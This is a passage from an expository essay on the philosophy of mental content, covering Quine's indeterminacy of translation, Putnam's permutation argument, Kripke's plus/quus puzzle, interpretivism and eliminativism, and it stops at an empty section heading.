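Quine imagined a translator who meets speakers of an unknown language. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". She asks "Gavagai?" when another rabbit appears, and the speaker agrees. When she asks again in front of an owl, he doesn't. A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still on its rabbit, and gets the same results from the same tests.

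1. If there is a fact about what a word refers to, physical facts settle it, and the only relevant ones are how speakers are disposed to respond to sentences in observable circumstances.
2. An undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is, and vice versa.
3. So speakers' responses fit "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well.
4. So there is no fact about which of the two "gavagai" refers to.

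A translator can't settle whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or to rabbit parts just by pointing to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. An ear isn't a foot, so a "yes" seems to favour whole rabbits, but the translator has to know which of the speaker's expressions means "is the same as". If the expression she uses means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about parts would also say yes. Gareth Evans and Fodor tried to improve on this test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard think that a complicated enough translation could survive any such test.

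Noam Chomsky objected that evidence in every science fits more than one theory, and physicists don't conclude from this that there are no electrons. Quine replied that accepting a theory of nature settles what electrons are like, but two translators could accept the same complete theory of nature and still disagree about how to translate "gavagai".

This reply depends on premise 1, which combines the claim that physical facts settle all the facts with the claim that only dispositions to respond are relevant to meaning. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since the state of a speaker's brain and the history of the species are physical too. If they can help to settle reference, a complete theory of nature would include the facts the translators need.

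Quine thought translation was possible. He recommended "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier, but he denied that it was the correct choice. In a passage that *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) reproduces, he wrote that if speakers' dispositions leave some questions about meaning open, "so much the worse for the terminology of meaning". The same reasoning applies to our own words. Searle and others find this unacceptable, because Anna surely knows, without observing her own behaviour, that she means rabbits. Some philosophers think that consciousness gives her thoughts the definite content that her behaviour doesn't provide.

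### Putnam's permutation

Putnam's argument doesn't assume that only behaviour matters. Suppose the world contains just three things: Felix the cat, Rex the dog and Polly the parrot. Rex chases Felix, and nobody else chases anybody. Let each name refer instead to the next animal in the list, with "Polly" referring to Felix, and shift what the other words apply to in the same way.

| Word | Usual reference | New reference |
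|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Felix |
| "is a cat" | Felix | Rex |
| "chases" | Rex → Felix | Polly → Rex |

Every sentence is still true or false as before:

| Sentence | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix is a cat" | True: "is a cat" applies to Felix | True: "is a cat" applies to Rex |
| "Polly is a cat" | False: it doesn't apply to Polly | False: it doesn't apply to Felix |
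| "Rex chases Felix" | True: "chases" applies to Rex → Felix | True: it applies to Polly → Rex |
| "Felix chases Rex" | False: it doesn't apply to Felix → Rex | False: it doesn't apply to Rex → Polly |

"Polly is a cat" is false even though "Polly" now refers to a cat, because "is a cat" now applies only to the dog.

Mathematicians call a swap like this a permutation, and it works for any number of objects. If π(*x*) is the object that replaces *x*, a word applies to *x* on the usual interpretation exactly when it applies to π(*x*) on the new one, so simple sentences keep their truth values. Sentences with "not", "and", "some" or "all" keep theirs too, because π gives each object its own replacement and leaves none out.

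Davidson's example shows that we can reinterpret a sentence's words while also preserving the conditions in which the sentence would be true. If "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in the same circumstances as before.

Putnam's argument is:

1. If anything fixes what our words refer to, it is that their referents must make the sentences of our total theory true.
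2. If one assignment of referents makes those sentences true, we can permute the objects to get others that do so equally well.
3. If we add a further condition, such as that cats must cause our uses of "cat", we only add another sentence to the theory. We can permute the referents of its words too, including "cause".
4. So nothing fixes what our words refer to.

PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam didn't accept radical indeterminacy himself and aimed his argument at metaphysical realists. On their view, the world is as it is independently of how we describe it, so even a theory that passed every test we could devise might be false.

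### Plus and quus

In 1982 Kripke published an argument that he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, although he presented it as the argument that had struck him and not necessarily as Wittgenstein's own. It concerns an odd function called *quus*, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines in this way:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

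Suppose Anna has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should say 5 to keep using the sign as she did before. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is absurd, but we should be able to say which fact about Anna makes it false.

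1. If Anna means plus by "+", some fact about her makes this so, and it makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57.
2. Her past answers don't do this, because plus and quus agree for all the numbers she has added.
3. Any instruction that she gave herself doesn't do it either. If she told herself to count two heaps together, the sceptic can say that "count" meant something quus-like too.
4. Her dispositions to answer don't do it.
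5. Nothing else does, such as a mental image, a special feeling or the greater simplicity of plus.
6. So no fact makes it the case that Anna means plus.

The argument about "+" could be made about any other word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes Boghossian's observation that the argument uses only features of content, so it would apply to anything that has content, including thoughts.

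### Dispositions

Most people's first reply is to deny premise 4. Perhaps the fact that Anna would have said 125 if asked last week makes it true that she meant plus. This reply doesn't help against Quine, who already counts speakers' dispositions as evidence. It looks promising against Kripke, but he raises three difficulties.

The first is that Anna's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for these numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break in infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Perhaps Anna is likewise disposed to add numbers she will never reach. Boghossian answers that the glass on Alpha Centauri could be just like the glass on Earth,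 whereas Anna might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she has the potential to be world champion.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, he will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function other than addition, and 28 is the correct answer. This is the disjunction problem again, with an error in addition instead of a cow misidentified on a dark night.

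Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that we count only dispositions that are stable when people are clear-headed, which excludes answers they give when drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Jones might mean one of the endless quus-like functions and still answer with sums when clear-headed, and those answers would then be mistakes. To rule this out, Warren seems to need to assume that Jones means plus. Warren could reply that this objection begs the question, since on his theory anyone with the right stable disposition does mean plus. But his theory also implies that someone who forgets to carry even when clear-headed never makes a mistake.

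Kripke's remaining difficulty is that what Anna means bears on what she *should* say, while her dispositions concern only what she *would* say. Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Nearly everyone accepts that a meaningful word has correct and incorrect uses, but many deny that this obliges people to use it correctly.

### Natural properties

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) rejects premise 3 of Putnam's argument, the claim that any further condition on reference is just more theory. If the condition is that cats must cause our uses of "cat", an interpretation has to *conform* to it. It isn't enough for an interpretation to make the sentence "Cats cause our uses of 'cat'" true by changing what "cause" refers to.

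Lewis also rejects Putnam's first premise, because he thinks reference depends on more than making our theory true. The referents should also be as natural as possible. Some classes consist of things that are objectively alike, such as bits of gold. Others are miscellaneous, such as the class containing the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Being a cat is less natural, but we could define it from them in fewer steps than we would need for a random collection. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances naturalness against making our theory true.

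This condition does well against permutations. To pick out the area 100 miles south of Rome, we first have to pick out Rome. A permutation might swap one natural class for another, such as cats for cherries, but words like "chases" and "purrs" would then stand for very strange things.

Lewis replies to Kripke that adding is more natural than quadding, because quadding involves doing one thing for small numbers and something else for large ones. He therefore denies premise 5, that nothing else about the case favours plus. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Other critics point out that Anna doesn't work out what she means from facts about naturalness. That objection is weaker, because a fact can determine what she means without being her reason for thinking that she means it.

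Naturalness is much less effective against Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Lewis as favouring rabbits over undetached rabbit parts as referents, but Lewis says in a footnote that the parts seem only a little less eligible, if at all. He accepts some moderate indeterminacy, and thinks a sensible realist should too.

### Biological purposes

Millikan appeals to history in reply, denying Quine's claim that only dispositions to respond are relevant and Kripke's claim that nothing else about Anna can settle what she means. Her example is a male hoverfly that intercepts a female by turning at an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. We could invent a quus-like rule that matches every turn his ancestors made but differs for some movement that none of them encountered. Millikan argues that the hoverfly doesn't have the function of following this rule, because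 the exception doesn't help explain why his ancestors found mates.

A hoverfly that turns the wrong way has therefore made a mistake, whatever it was disposed to do. This avoids the difficulty about Smith and doesn't require the hoverfly to interpret an instruction. But the ancestors' turns fit both rules, so Millikan has to assume that the simpler one gives the real explanation. That is plausible but close to Lewis's assumption that some ways of going on are objectively more natural.

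The idea is also harder to apply to arithmetic. Selection didn't favour people for adding very large numbers, so the function of Anna's use of "+" would have to come from more general capacities for learning. Against Quine, the reply faces the same kind of problem that arose for the frog's state, whose function fits several contents. A hunter who catches an undetached rabbit part also catches a rabbit, so a history of successful hunting doesn't favour either interpretation.

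### Davidson's principle of charity

Interpretivists accept that some indeterminacy remains but deny that this makes content unreal. On their view, Anna's beliefs are those that the best interpretation attributes to her. If several interpretations are equally good, no further fact makes one of them the right one.

Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker without knowing in advance what the speaker means or believes. The difficulty is that people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter has two unknowns and only one kind of evidence. Suppose Anna knows no German and wants to understand Karl. Davidson's procedure is roughly this:

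1. Observe which sentences Karl holds true, and when. He holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him.
2. Assume that he is rational and that his beliefs are mostly like those anyone would have in his situation. He therefore probably believes that it is raining.
3. Form the hypothesis that "Es regnet" is true in Karl's language if and only if it is raining.
4. Test it on other occasions, and compare sentences that share words to work out what each word contributes.
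5. If Karl's behaviour stops making sense, revise the hypothesis or attribute a mistake to him.

The assumption in step 2 is the *principle of charity*. In Davidson's version, Anna tries to make Karl as intelligible as possible, even if that sometimes means treating him as mistaken. When he calls a fox *Hund*, Anna could decide that the word means *dog or fox*. But if he elsewhere distinguishes the two animals, it makes better sense to suppose he mistook the fox for a dog. Chisholm had objected that Carnap couldn't explain such mistakes without appealing to belief. Davidson accepts that we have to work out belief and meaning together.

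Sometimes the principle of charity doesn't select a single interpretation. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means *green* by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means *blue* and is wrong about them. Davidson thinks either will do if we adjust the rest of the interpretation to match. He compares the choice to measuring temperature. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, but having two scales doesn't make temperature any less real.

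Lewis wanted stricter conditions. For example, the beliefs and desires we attribute to a speaker should give him reasons for what he does. If two interpretations met every condition perfectly and still attributed radically different beliefs, Lewis would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the conditions. Davidson and Dennett don't expect a complete set of conditions to rule out such cases.

### The intentional stance

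Dennett begins with prediction. We can predict what something will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, which he calls the *physical stance*. For an alarm clock it is easier to take the *design stance*, and assume that the clock will do what its designers meant it to do. For people, and perhaps for other complex things, we usually take the *intentional stance*:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
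2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purposes.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever makes most sense in the light of those beliefs and desires.

If someone throws a brick at Maria, we can predict that she will duck because she will see it coming and doesn't want it to hit her. We could never make this prediction in time by tracing the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals from her eyes to her muscles.

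In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a certain virus, while for an interpretationist it is more like asking whether they have style or talent. Dennett looks for a position between the two. He holds that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that people can reliably predict from the intentional stance. This seems to make belief depend on what predictors find useful, so he needs to explain in what sense the beliefs are really there.

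### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers by asking when a pattern of any kind is real. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black squares. He then adds random errors, or noise.

We can always send someone the picture by listing every dot as black or white, which takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can instead send the rule for drawing the squares and a list of the exceptions. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 dots, so the total is 50 + 9 × 10 = 140 bits. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list.

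The pattern can survive a lot of noise. If 25% of the dots are wrong, it would take too many bits to identify each of them separately, but there are more efficient codes. If a proportion *p* of the dots is wrong, the average number of bits we need per dot to record the errors can't be less than:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.25 this is about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits for the whole picture. Including the rule brings the total to about 780 bits, which is still less than 900. For *p* = 0.5 it is 1 bit per dot, so the rule saves nothing and no pattern remains.

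In the same way, Dennett thinks, beliefs and desires let us describe and predict people's behaviour far more briefly than any account of their physical states could. Even people who doubt the method can see that it succeeds. By contrast, nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers find in human affairs.

This approach also seems to favour plus over quus, since the rule for quus needs an extra clause. But a rule's length depends on the language we write it in. In a language with a word for quus but none for plus, the rule for plus would need the extra clause. For a large body of data, the choice of language makes little difference, because a short set of definitions is enough to translate between the two. But the rules for plus and quus differ in length by only about as much as those definitions add, so compression alone can't decide between them, and something like Lewis's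 naturalness is also needed. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more realist criterion, on which a system has a pattern if a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of it.

Two patterns can also be present in the same data. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behavior much better than chance, but they sometimes disagree, and each treats their own errors as noise. One day Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thinks that even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones's interpretation may be just as good in the long run, and that no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of what Ella believes and wants.

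Dennett therefore rejects Davidson's comparison with temperature. Switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze, whereas Brown and Jones make different predictions. This indeterminacy is much more worrying than the one between rabbits and rabbit parts. Dennett allows that someone who examined Ella's brain closely enough could have predicted what she did, but only by giving up the intentional stance for another one.

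### A thermostat, a chess program and a look-up table

According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, Dennett sometimes extends the intentional stance even to thermostats, which we could describe as believing the room is too cold and wanting it to be warmer. But "It switches the heating on below 20 degrees" is at least as short and predicts just as much, so the standard of compression gives us no reason to attribute beliefs to a thermostat. Interpretivists needn't find a sharp line between thermostats and people, because attributing beliefs can compress a description to a greater or lesser degree.

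Dennett imagines a chess program running in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The configuration might fill about ten trillion squares. To predict the program's next move from the rule for the squares, we would have to calculate their states through hundreds of thousands of generations. Someone who knows chess can instead ask what a good player would do. This takes far less work, but the prediction may be wrong, since the program might play badly.

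On Dennett's view, a chess program has beliefs and desires about the game. Putnam's argument suggests that we should be careful about specifying their content, because any other game with the same structure, perhaps one about armies, would fit the program's moves equally well. Interpretivists can accept this, because both interpretations capture the same pattern. But it means that the program's beliefs are much less definite than those of a person who also buys chess sets and talks about Carlsen.

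In Ned Block's example, the most difficult of the three, programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour and keep those in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Such a list could never exist in practice. If people could choose from just 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, it would need 10⁶⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But if it did exist, the machine would answer as intelligently as a person while only looking things up.

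In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses *psychologism* for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processes that produce it. If the machine isn't intelligent, psychologism is right, and having beliefs takes more than behaving in ways we can predict from the intentional stance. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This objection is partly right if the list covers only an hour of typing, since a person can go on talking for longer and can also do things other than type. But Block's definition concerns systems alike in everything they do or would do, and we could imagine a list that covers a lifetime of behaviour.

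Interpretivists can then accept that the machine has beliefs, which is easier to say of a machine that could never exist. Or they can require the right kind of inner process, such as one that works out its answers from stored information. The second option is more plausible, but interpretivists who take it concede to realists that beliefs depend on something besides the pattern in behaviour.

### Do interpreters need content first?

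According to interpretivism, Anna's beliefs consist in her being open to interpretation, but interpreting Anna involves having beliefs about her. If the interpreter's beliefs depend on a further interpreter, and so on, the explanation never ends. If some interpreters have beliefs that don't depend on interpretation, interpretivism isn't true of them, and it is hard to see why it should be true of Anna.

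Dennett's account of patterns answers the regress. A pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The first people with beliefs didn't need an interpreter, just as the squares in Dennett's picture would still be there if nobody looked at it. An interpreter discovers the pattern in Anna's behaviour, and someone else can discover a similar pattern in the interpreter's behaviour.

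But Dennett also says that a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognise, and that observers choose between rival patterns on practical grounds. Those grounds include how dangerous errors would be and how much effort a prediction is worth, so they seem to depend on what observers want. Dennett can reply that we don't have to make most of these choices ourselves, because biological and cultural evolution has already built them into our senses and our everyday ways of explaining each other.

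That would explain how people came to prefer certain patterns before anyone could think about the choice. It doesn't help with Ella's case, where both patterns are real and evolution hasn't favored either. On Dennett's view, whether she intended to kill herself then depends on which interpretation we adopt. Realists will find this very hard to accept, since it seems Ella either had the intention or didn't, regardless of which interpretation Brown and Jones find useful.

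## Eliminativism: arguments that mental content does not exist

If nothing settles what Ella intended except rival interpretations, one might conclude that she had no intention at all. Eliminativists draw conclusions like this about everyone. Three quite different claims go by the name:

- There are no beliefs, desires or similar states.
- Brains have internal states that guide behaviour, but none of these states has content.
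- Basic minds, such as those of frogs, have no content, although people who have learned a language have contentful thoughts.

If beliefs have content by definition, then without content there are no beliefs. But content could exist without beliefs, since a brain might represent its surroundings in a map-like way and still contain nothing that corresponds to the belief that it is raining. Someone who denies content only to basic minds can accept that Anna believes Salzburg has a castle, while denying that her visual system represents the castle's walls.

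The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* explains elimination by comparing light with demons. When physicists found that light is electromagnetic radiation, they changed their minds about its nature but still believed in it. The modern theory of schizophrenia, however, includes nothing similar enough to demons to be identified with them. Eliminativists expect that scientific theories of the mind will likewise include nothing similar enough to beliefs, or contents, to be identified with them.

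### Churchland's case against folk psychology

The best-known argument is about beliefs and desires. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and beliefs and desires are among the things it posits.
2. It leaves much of mental life unexplained.
3. It has hardly improved in over two thousand years.
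4. It doesn't connect with the sciences that study the brain.
5. The posits of theories with a record like this have often turned out not to exist.
6. So there is a serious possibility that beliefs and desires don't exist.

Churchland supports premise 1 by listing some laws that everyone tacitly knows. For example, people who fear that something is so want it not to be so, and people who hope for something and discover that it has happened are pleased. He compares these with the laws of physics. "Believes that Tom is tall" relates a person to a proposition, just as "has a mass of 5 kilograms" relates a thing to a number. Folk laws rely on logical relations between the propositions, as physical laws rely on arithmetical relations between the numbers. For Churchland, intentionality is a structural feature of the concepts in a theory rather than a great mystery of nature.

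Some philosophers and psychologists reply that we don't use a theory to understand each other. According to simulation theorists, Karl predicts what Anna will do by imagining himself in her situation and seeing what he would decide. Even if they are right, this does little to defend the existence of beliefs, because eliminativism requires only that we have a concept of belief and that nothing comes close to fitting it. As the Encyclopedia points out, cherubs presumably don't belong to any scientific theory, and that is no reason to think they might exist.

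Churchland's examples for premise 2 include mental illness, sleep, memory and the ability to hit a moving car with a snowball. The usual reply is that an incomplete theory needn't be false. A railway timetable can be accurate without explaining how engines work. Learning is a harder case because infants and animals learn a great deal without language. If learning consisted in storing and manipulating beliefs, they would need that skill before they could learn, but Churchland thinks the skill is itself learned. Fodor would answer that a language-like system of thought is innate. A defender of folk psychology could also say that only some learning involves beliefs.

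On premise 3, Churchland claims that we explain people's behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. He adds that people now apply folk psychology to fewer things, since they once thought that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous. His critics answer that folk psychology has inspired productive research in scientific psychology. Its narrower use also proves little, because a theory that fails for the wind may still be right about people.

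Functionalists reply to premise 4 that they define a belief by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of, so they don't expect to find beliefs in a description of neurons. Churchland responds that the same defence would have saved alchemy, a terrible theory. Alchemists thought metals shine and melt because of a spirit called mercury. When chemistry arrived, a clever alchemist could have said that "being ensouled by mercury" was only a functional state, a disposition to reflect light, turn liquid when heated and so on.

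The alchemy story shows that we can't vindicate a theory just by calling its posits functional. But the predictive success that Dennett emphasises is strong evidence that folk psychology is unlike alchemy. Churchland accepts that this success is substantial, but he suspects that we apply the theory selectively and overlook its failures. People who believed in phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, were also impressed by their theory. The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't explain why predictions based on people's beliefs so often come true.

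Churchland concludes only that we should take elimination seriously. He imagines a future science that describes brain states as solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. A spoken sentence would be a one-dimensional projection of such a shape, like a shadow on a wall. There would be no beliefs as we conceive of them, but the sentence would still carry information about the speaker's state. His argument therefore counts much more against sentence-like beliefs than against content in general, and in later work he described patterns of neural activity as maps.

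In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a more specific argument for the same conclusion about beliefs. In Stich's summary, we ordinarily treat beliefs as "functionally discrete" states that we can interpret and that cause behaviour. Suppose Anna believes that there is food in the kitchen and also believes that her phone is there. If she goes in, it makes sense to ask which belief caused her to. But some neural network models store everything they have learned across the same set of connections, so no separate part of the network corresponds to either belief. If human memory works like this, the question about Anna has no answer. Some critics reply that careful analysis can identify separate pieces of information in such networks. Others, including Dennett, think the ordinary idea of belief never required beliefs to be separate in this way.

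### Mrs T and the similarity account

Stich had already raised a different problem, about content itself, in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. The chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. President McKinley's assassination in 1901 had shocked her deeply, and she often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, when someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died.

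Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she no longer believed McKinley was assassinated. Suppose, though, that her illness had erased her other beliefs and left this state untouched. If the other beliefs had somehow come back, the state would have interacted with them just as before. It would therefore have kept all its causal powers, although we would no longer describe it in the same way. Stich infers that how we describe a belief depends partly on the beliefs around it.

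There was also no moment at which Mrs T stopped believing it. Her state just became less and less like the one that we would express with the same words. In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich proposes that similarity is what belief reports are about. If Karl says "Anna believes that it is raining", he means roughly that Anna is in a state similar to the one that would normally lie behind his own statement "It is raining". Two people's states can be similar in three ways:

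- in their causes and effects;
- in the other beliefs that surround them;
- in what the words that express them refer to.

Context determines how much each kind of similarity matters. Stich imagines the producers of a quiz show choosing a question that little Alice will get wrong. One suggests asking what E equals in Einstein's equation, and another objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection sounds right, although Alice understands no physics. If she needed to use the equation to solve a problem, we would say she didn't know it. Similarly, whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba depends on whether we are comparing climate or politics.

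If this account is right, someone who ascribes content is comparing another person with themselves. Stich thought this made content useless for science, because the way a psychologist classified mental states by content would vary with the context and with the psychologist's own beliefs. Classification would also break down for small children and people with severe mental illness, whose beliefs may be too unlike ours for any of our sentences to fit, even if their internal states cause behaviour in an orderly way. He concluded that psychologists should classify mental states only by their formal properties, which determine how the states affect one another. Like the shapes of written symbols, these properties can be described without mentioning what the states are about.

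A realist can object that Stich's account concerns how we ascribe content, not content itself. Whether two towns count as "near" each other depends on who is asking and why, but the distance between them doesn't. Teleosemantic contents, if there are any, don't depend on the ascriber's beliefs either. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich later made a related point about Mrs T. Vision scientists ascribe contents to states of the visual system according to what those states track in the world, and Mrs T's memory loss would have made little or no difference to these contents. So the everyday notion of content may depend on the observer while a scientific notion doesn't.

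### Why Stich changed his mind

Beliefs could exist even if everyday content has no place in science. Weeds exist, for example, though botanists have no use for the category. Ramsey thinks we should call the rejection of such a category "kind dissolution" and keep the name "eliminativism" for the view that nothing belongs to the category. Tümkaya disagrees and argues that eliminative materialists have mainly recommended revising our concepts as science advances.

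Stich also came to doubt Churchland's kind of argument, which moves from the claim that folk psychology is badly wrong to the claim that there are no beliefs. William Lycan had pointed out that the argument needs a further premise about what the word "belief" refers to. On a *description* theory, a theoretical term refers to whatever roughly fits what the theory says about it. If nothing roughly fits what folk psychology says about beliefs, "belief" refers to nothing. On a *causal-historical* theory, a term refers to whatever its use traces back to, even if speakers are badly mistaken about that thing. People who thought the stars were holes in the sky were still talking about stars. So on this theory, we could be wrong about nearly everything to do with beliefs and still have them.

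At first Stich thought that the truth of eliminativism depended on which of two theories of reference was correct. He and Michael Bishop later argued that neither theory would settle it. Philosophers can describe endlessly many relations between words and things, and a theory of reference picks one of them. To conclude that there are no beliefs, we would also have to know that if "belief" doesn't stand in that relation to anything, then beliefs don't exist. Nobody has shown how to establish this for either theory.

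The Encyclopedia replies that nobody needs a theory of reference to see that "demon" refers to nothing. This is true, and it shows that elimination is possible. But eliminativists and their opponents disagree about whether beliefs are more like demons or more like light, and the reply doesn't help us decide that.

Stich also changed his view of science. In 1983 he had assumed that all serious psychology would gradually become computational. Instead, psychologists who study biases in judgement, or how children come to understand other minds, constantly talk about beliefs and desires, and their fields are flourishing. He adds that they may be using a different notion of content from the everyday one. If they aren't, it is puzzling that such a vague and context-dependent notion works so well. He finds a possible answer in Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that talk of representation is a scientific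 model, since scientists often leave it vague how a model resembles its target. Stich has also lost confidence in his original evidence, which was largely his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and students.

### Rosenberg and the sea slug

Alexander Rosenberg denies that anything in the brain has content. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), he asks how one clump of matter could be about another. Suppose Anna is thinking about Paris, and a group of her neurons carries the thought. The neurons don't look like Paris, and they can't be about Paris the way a road sign is about deer, because a sign needs someone to interpret it. If other neurons interpret the first group, they have to be about Paris too, and we still have to explain how they could be.

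His argument from neuroscience relies on Eric Kandel's research on learning in sea slugs:

1. When a sea slug learns to withdraw its gill, the connections between its neurons change. We can explain this completely without saying that the neurons are about anything.
2. Human brains store what they learn through the same kinds of change, in vastly greater numbers.
3. More changes of the same kind don't add up to content.
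4. So nothing that a human brain stores is about anything.

If it seems to Anna that her thoughts are about Paris, Rosenberg says, introspection is misleading her.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Anyone who thinks content depends on structure, as a map's does, will expect a large, organised brain to have contents that a few neurons lack. A teleosemanticist might instead reject premise 1 and say the slug's state has a simple content because of the state's function. The argument about Paris has a similar gap. Resemblance and interpretation aren't the only possible explanations of how a state can be about something, and Rosenberg's argument works only if the others fail too.

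Failure to naturalise intentionality might not show that mental content is unreal. Nobody has defined "chair" in the vocabulary of physics, but we don't conclude that chairs don't exist. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Stephen Stich and Stephen Laurence looked for, but did not find, a sense of "naturalism" on which it is plausible both that intentionality can't be naturalised and that this would be a reason to deny that it is real.

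### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin's position is more moderate, since they deny content only to basic minds. They argue that naturalists face a *hard problem of content*:

1. A state has content only if it presents things as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false.
2. Covariance doesn't do this. Tree rings covary with a tree's age, but they don't make a claim about it that could be false.
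3. In explaining basic minds, naturalists can appeal only to covariance and to biological functions.
4. A state that has the function of covarying with something still makes no claim about it.
5. So naturalists should accept that basic minds have no content.

Hutto and Myin hold that a frog's response is directed at flies because of the frog's evolutionary history, and they call this directedness *Ur-intentionality*. In effect, they keep Millikan's account of what signals are for but drop the claim that signals are true or false. On their view, content arises only with language and the social practice of making claims, which people can challenge and correct.

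Mann and Pain think the argument conflates the requirement that contentful states can be true or false with the requirement that they represent a thing in a particular way. Lois's thoughts, for example, represent one man sometimes as Superman and sometimes as Clark Kent.

They argue that Millikan's theory meets the requirement about truth because it doesn't build content out of covariance. The honeybees that dance and the ones that watch evolved together, so each dance has a place it is *supposed* to correspond to, regardless of what dances actually correlate with. A dance can therefore be false, or true by accident, as when a confused bee indicates the right spot.

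John Haugeland doubted that biology can provide this kind of error. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with a rare pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally edible. Haugeland denied that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, since every normal bird responds to both. He thought that to represent yellow, they would need some commitment to how objects behave, like that of a person who checks a colour in a second way. Mann and Pain reply that such a commitment might be a function that comes from learning or culture. Millikan's theory also suggests a more direct answer. Avoiding butterflies helped the birds' ancestors when the butterflies were poisonous, so the birds are wrong about the striped ones, though not about their colour.

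Mann and Pain reject the other requirement. In their example, Fred doesn't know that his neighbour Sam Clemens is Mark Twain. He is only mildly interested to read that Twain has died, but he is upset to hear that Clemens has. Hutto and Myin think a theory of content has to distinguish Fred's two beliefs, and that facts about selection can't do this. Mann and Pain agree that Millikan's theory gives the beliefs the same content. On her view, Fred unknowingly has two mental structures for keeping track of the same man, and each belief uses a different one. This difference in the beliefs' vehicles explains why only the second piece of news upsets him.

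This is a good reply to the claim that teleosemantics can't deliver truth and falsity. But Mann and Pain also worry that the dispute is only verbal. Both sides agree about how the frog's eyes and tongue evolved together and why snapping at a shadow fails. Millikan calls the condition for success a truth condition, and Hutto and Myin don't. If that is the whole disagreement, the claim that basic minds have no content is much less dramatic than it sounds.

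Hutto and Myin also have to explain how language could begin. They can't follow Grice and say that the first speakers intended their listeners to believe something, because such an intention would already have content. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that all the main approaches have a version of this difficulty, including teleosemantics, predictive processing and enactivism, the tradition Hutto and Myin belong to. Each one, when it tries to explain how representation first arises, relies at some point on a system that is already organised to represent. If social practices can turn responses without content into claims, Hutto and Myin also need to explain why natural selection could never do anything similar.

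### Ramsey's job description challenge

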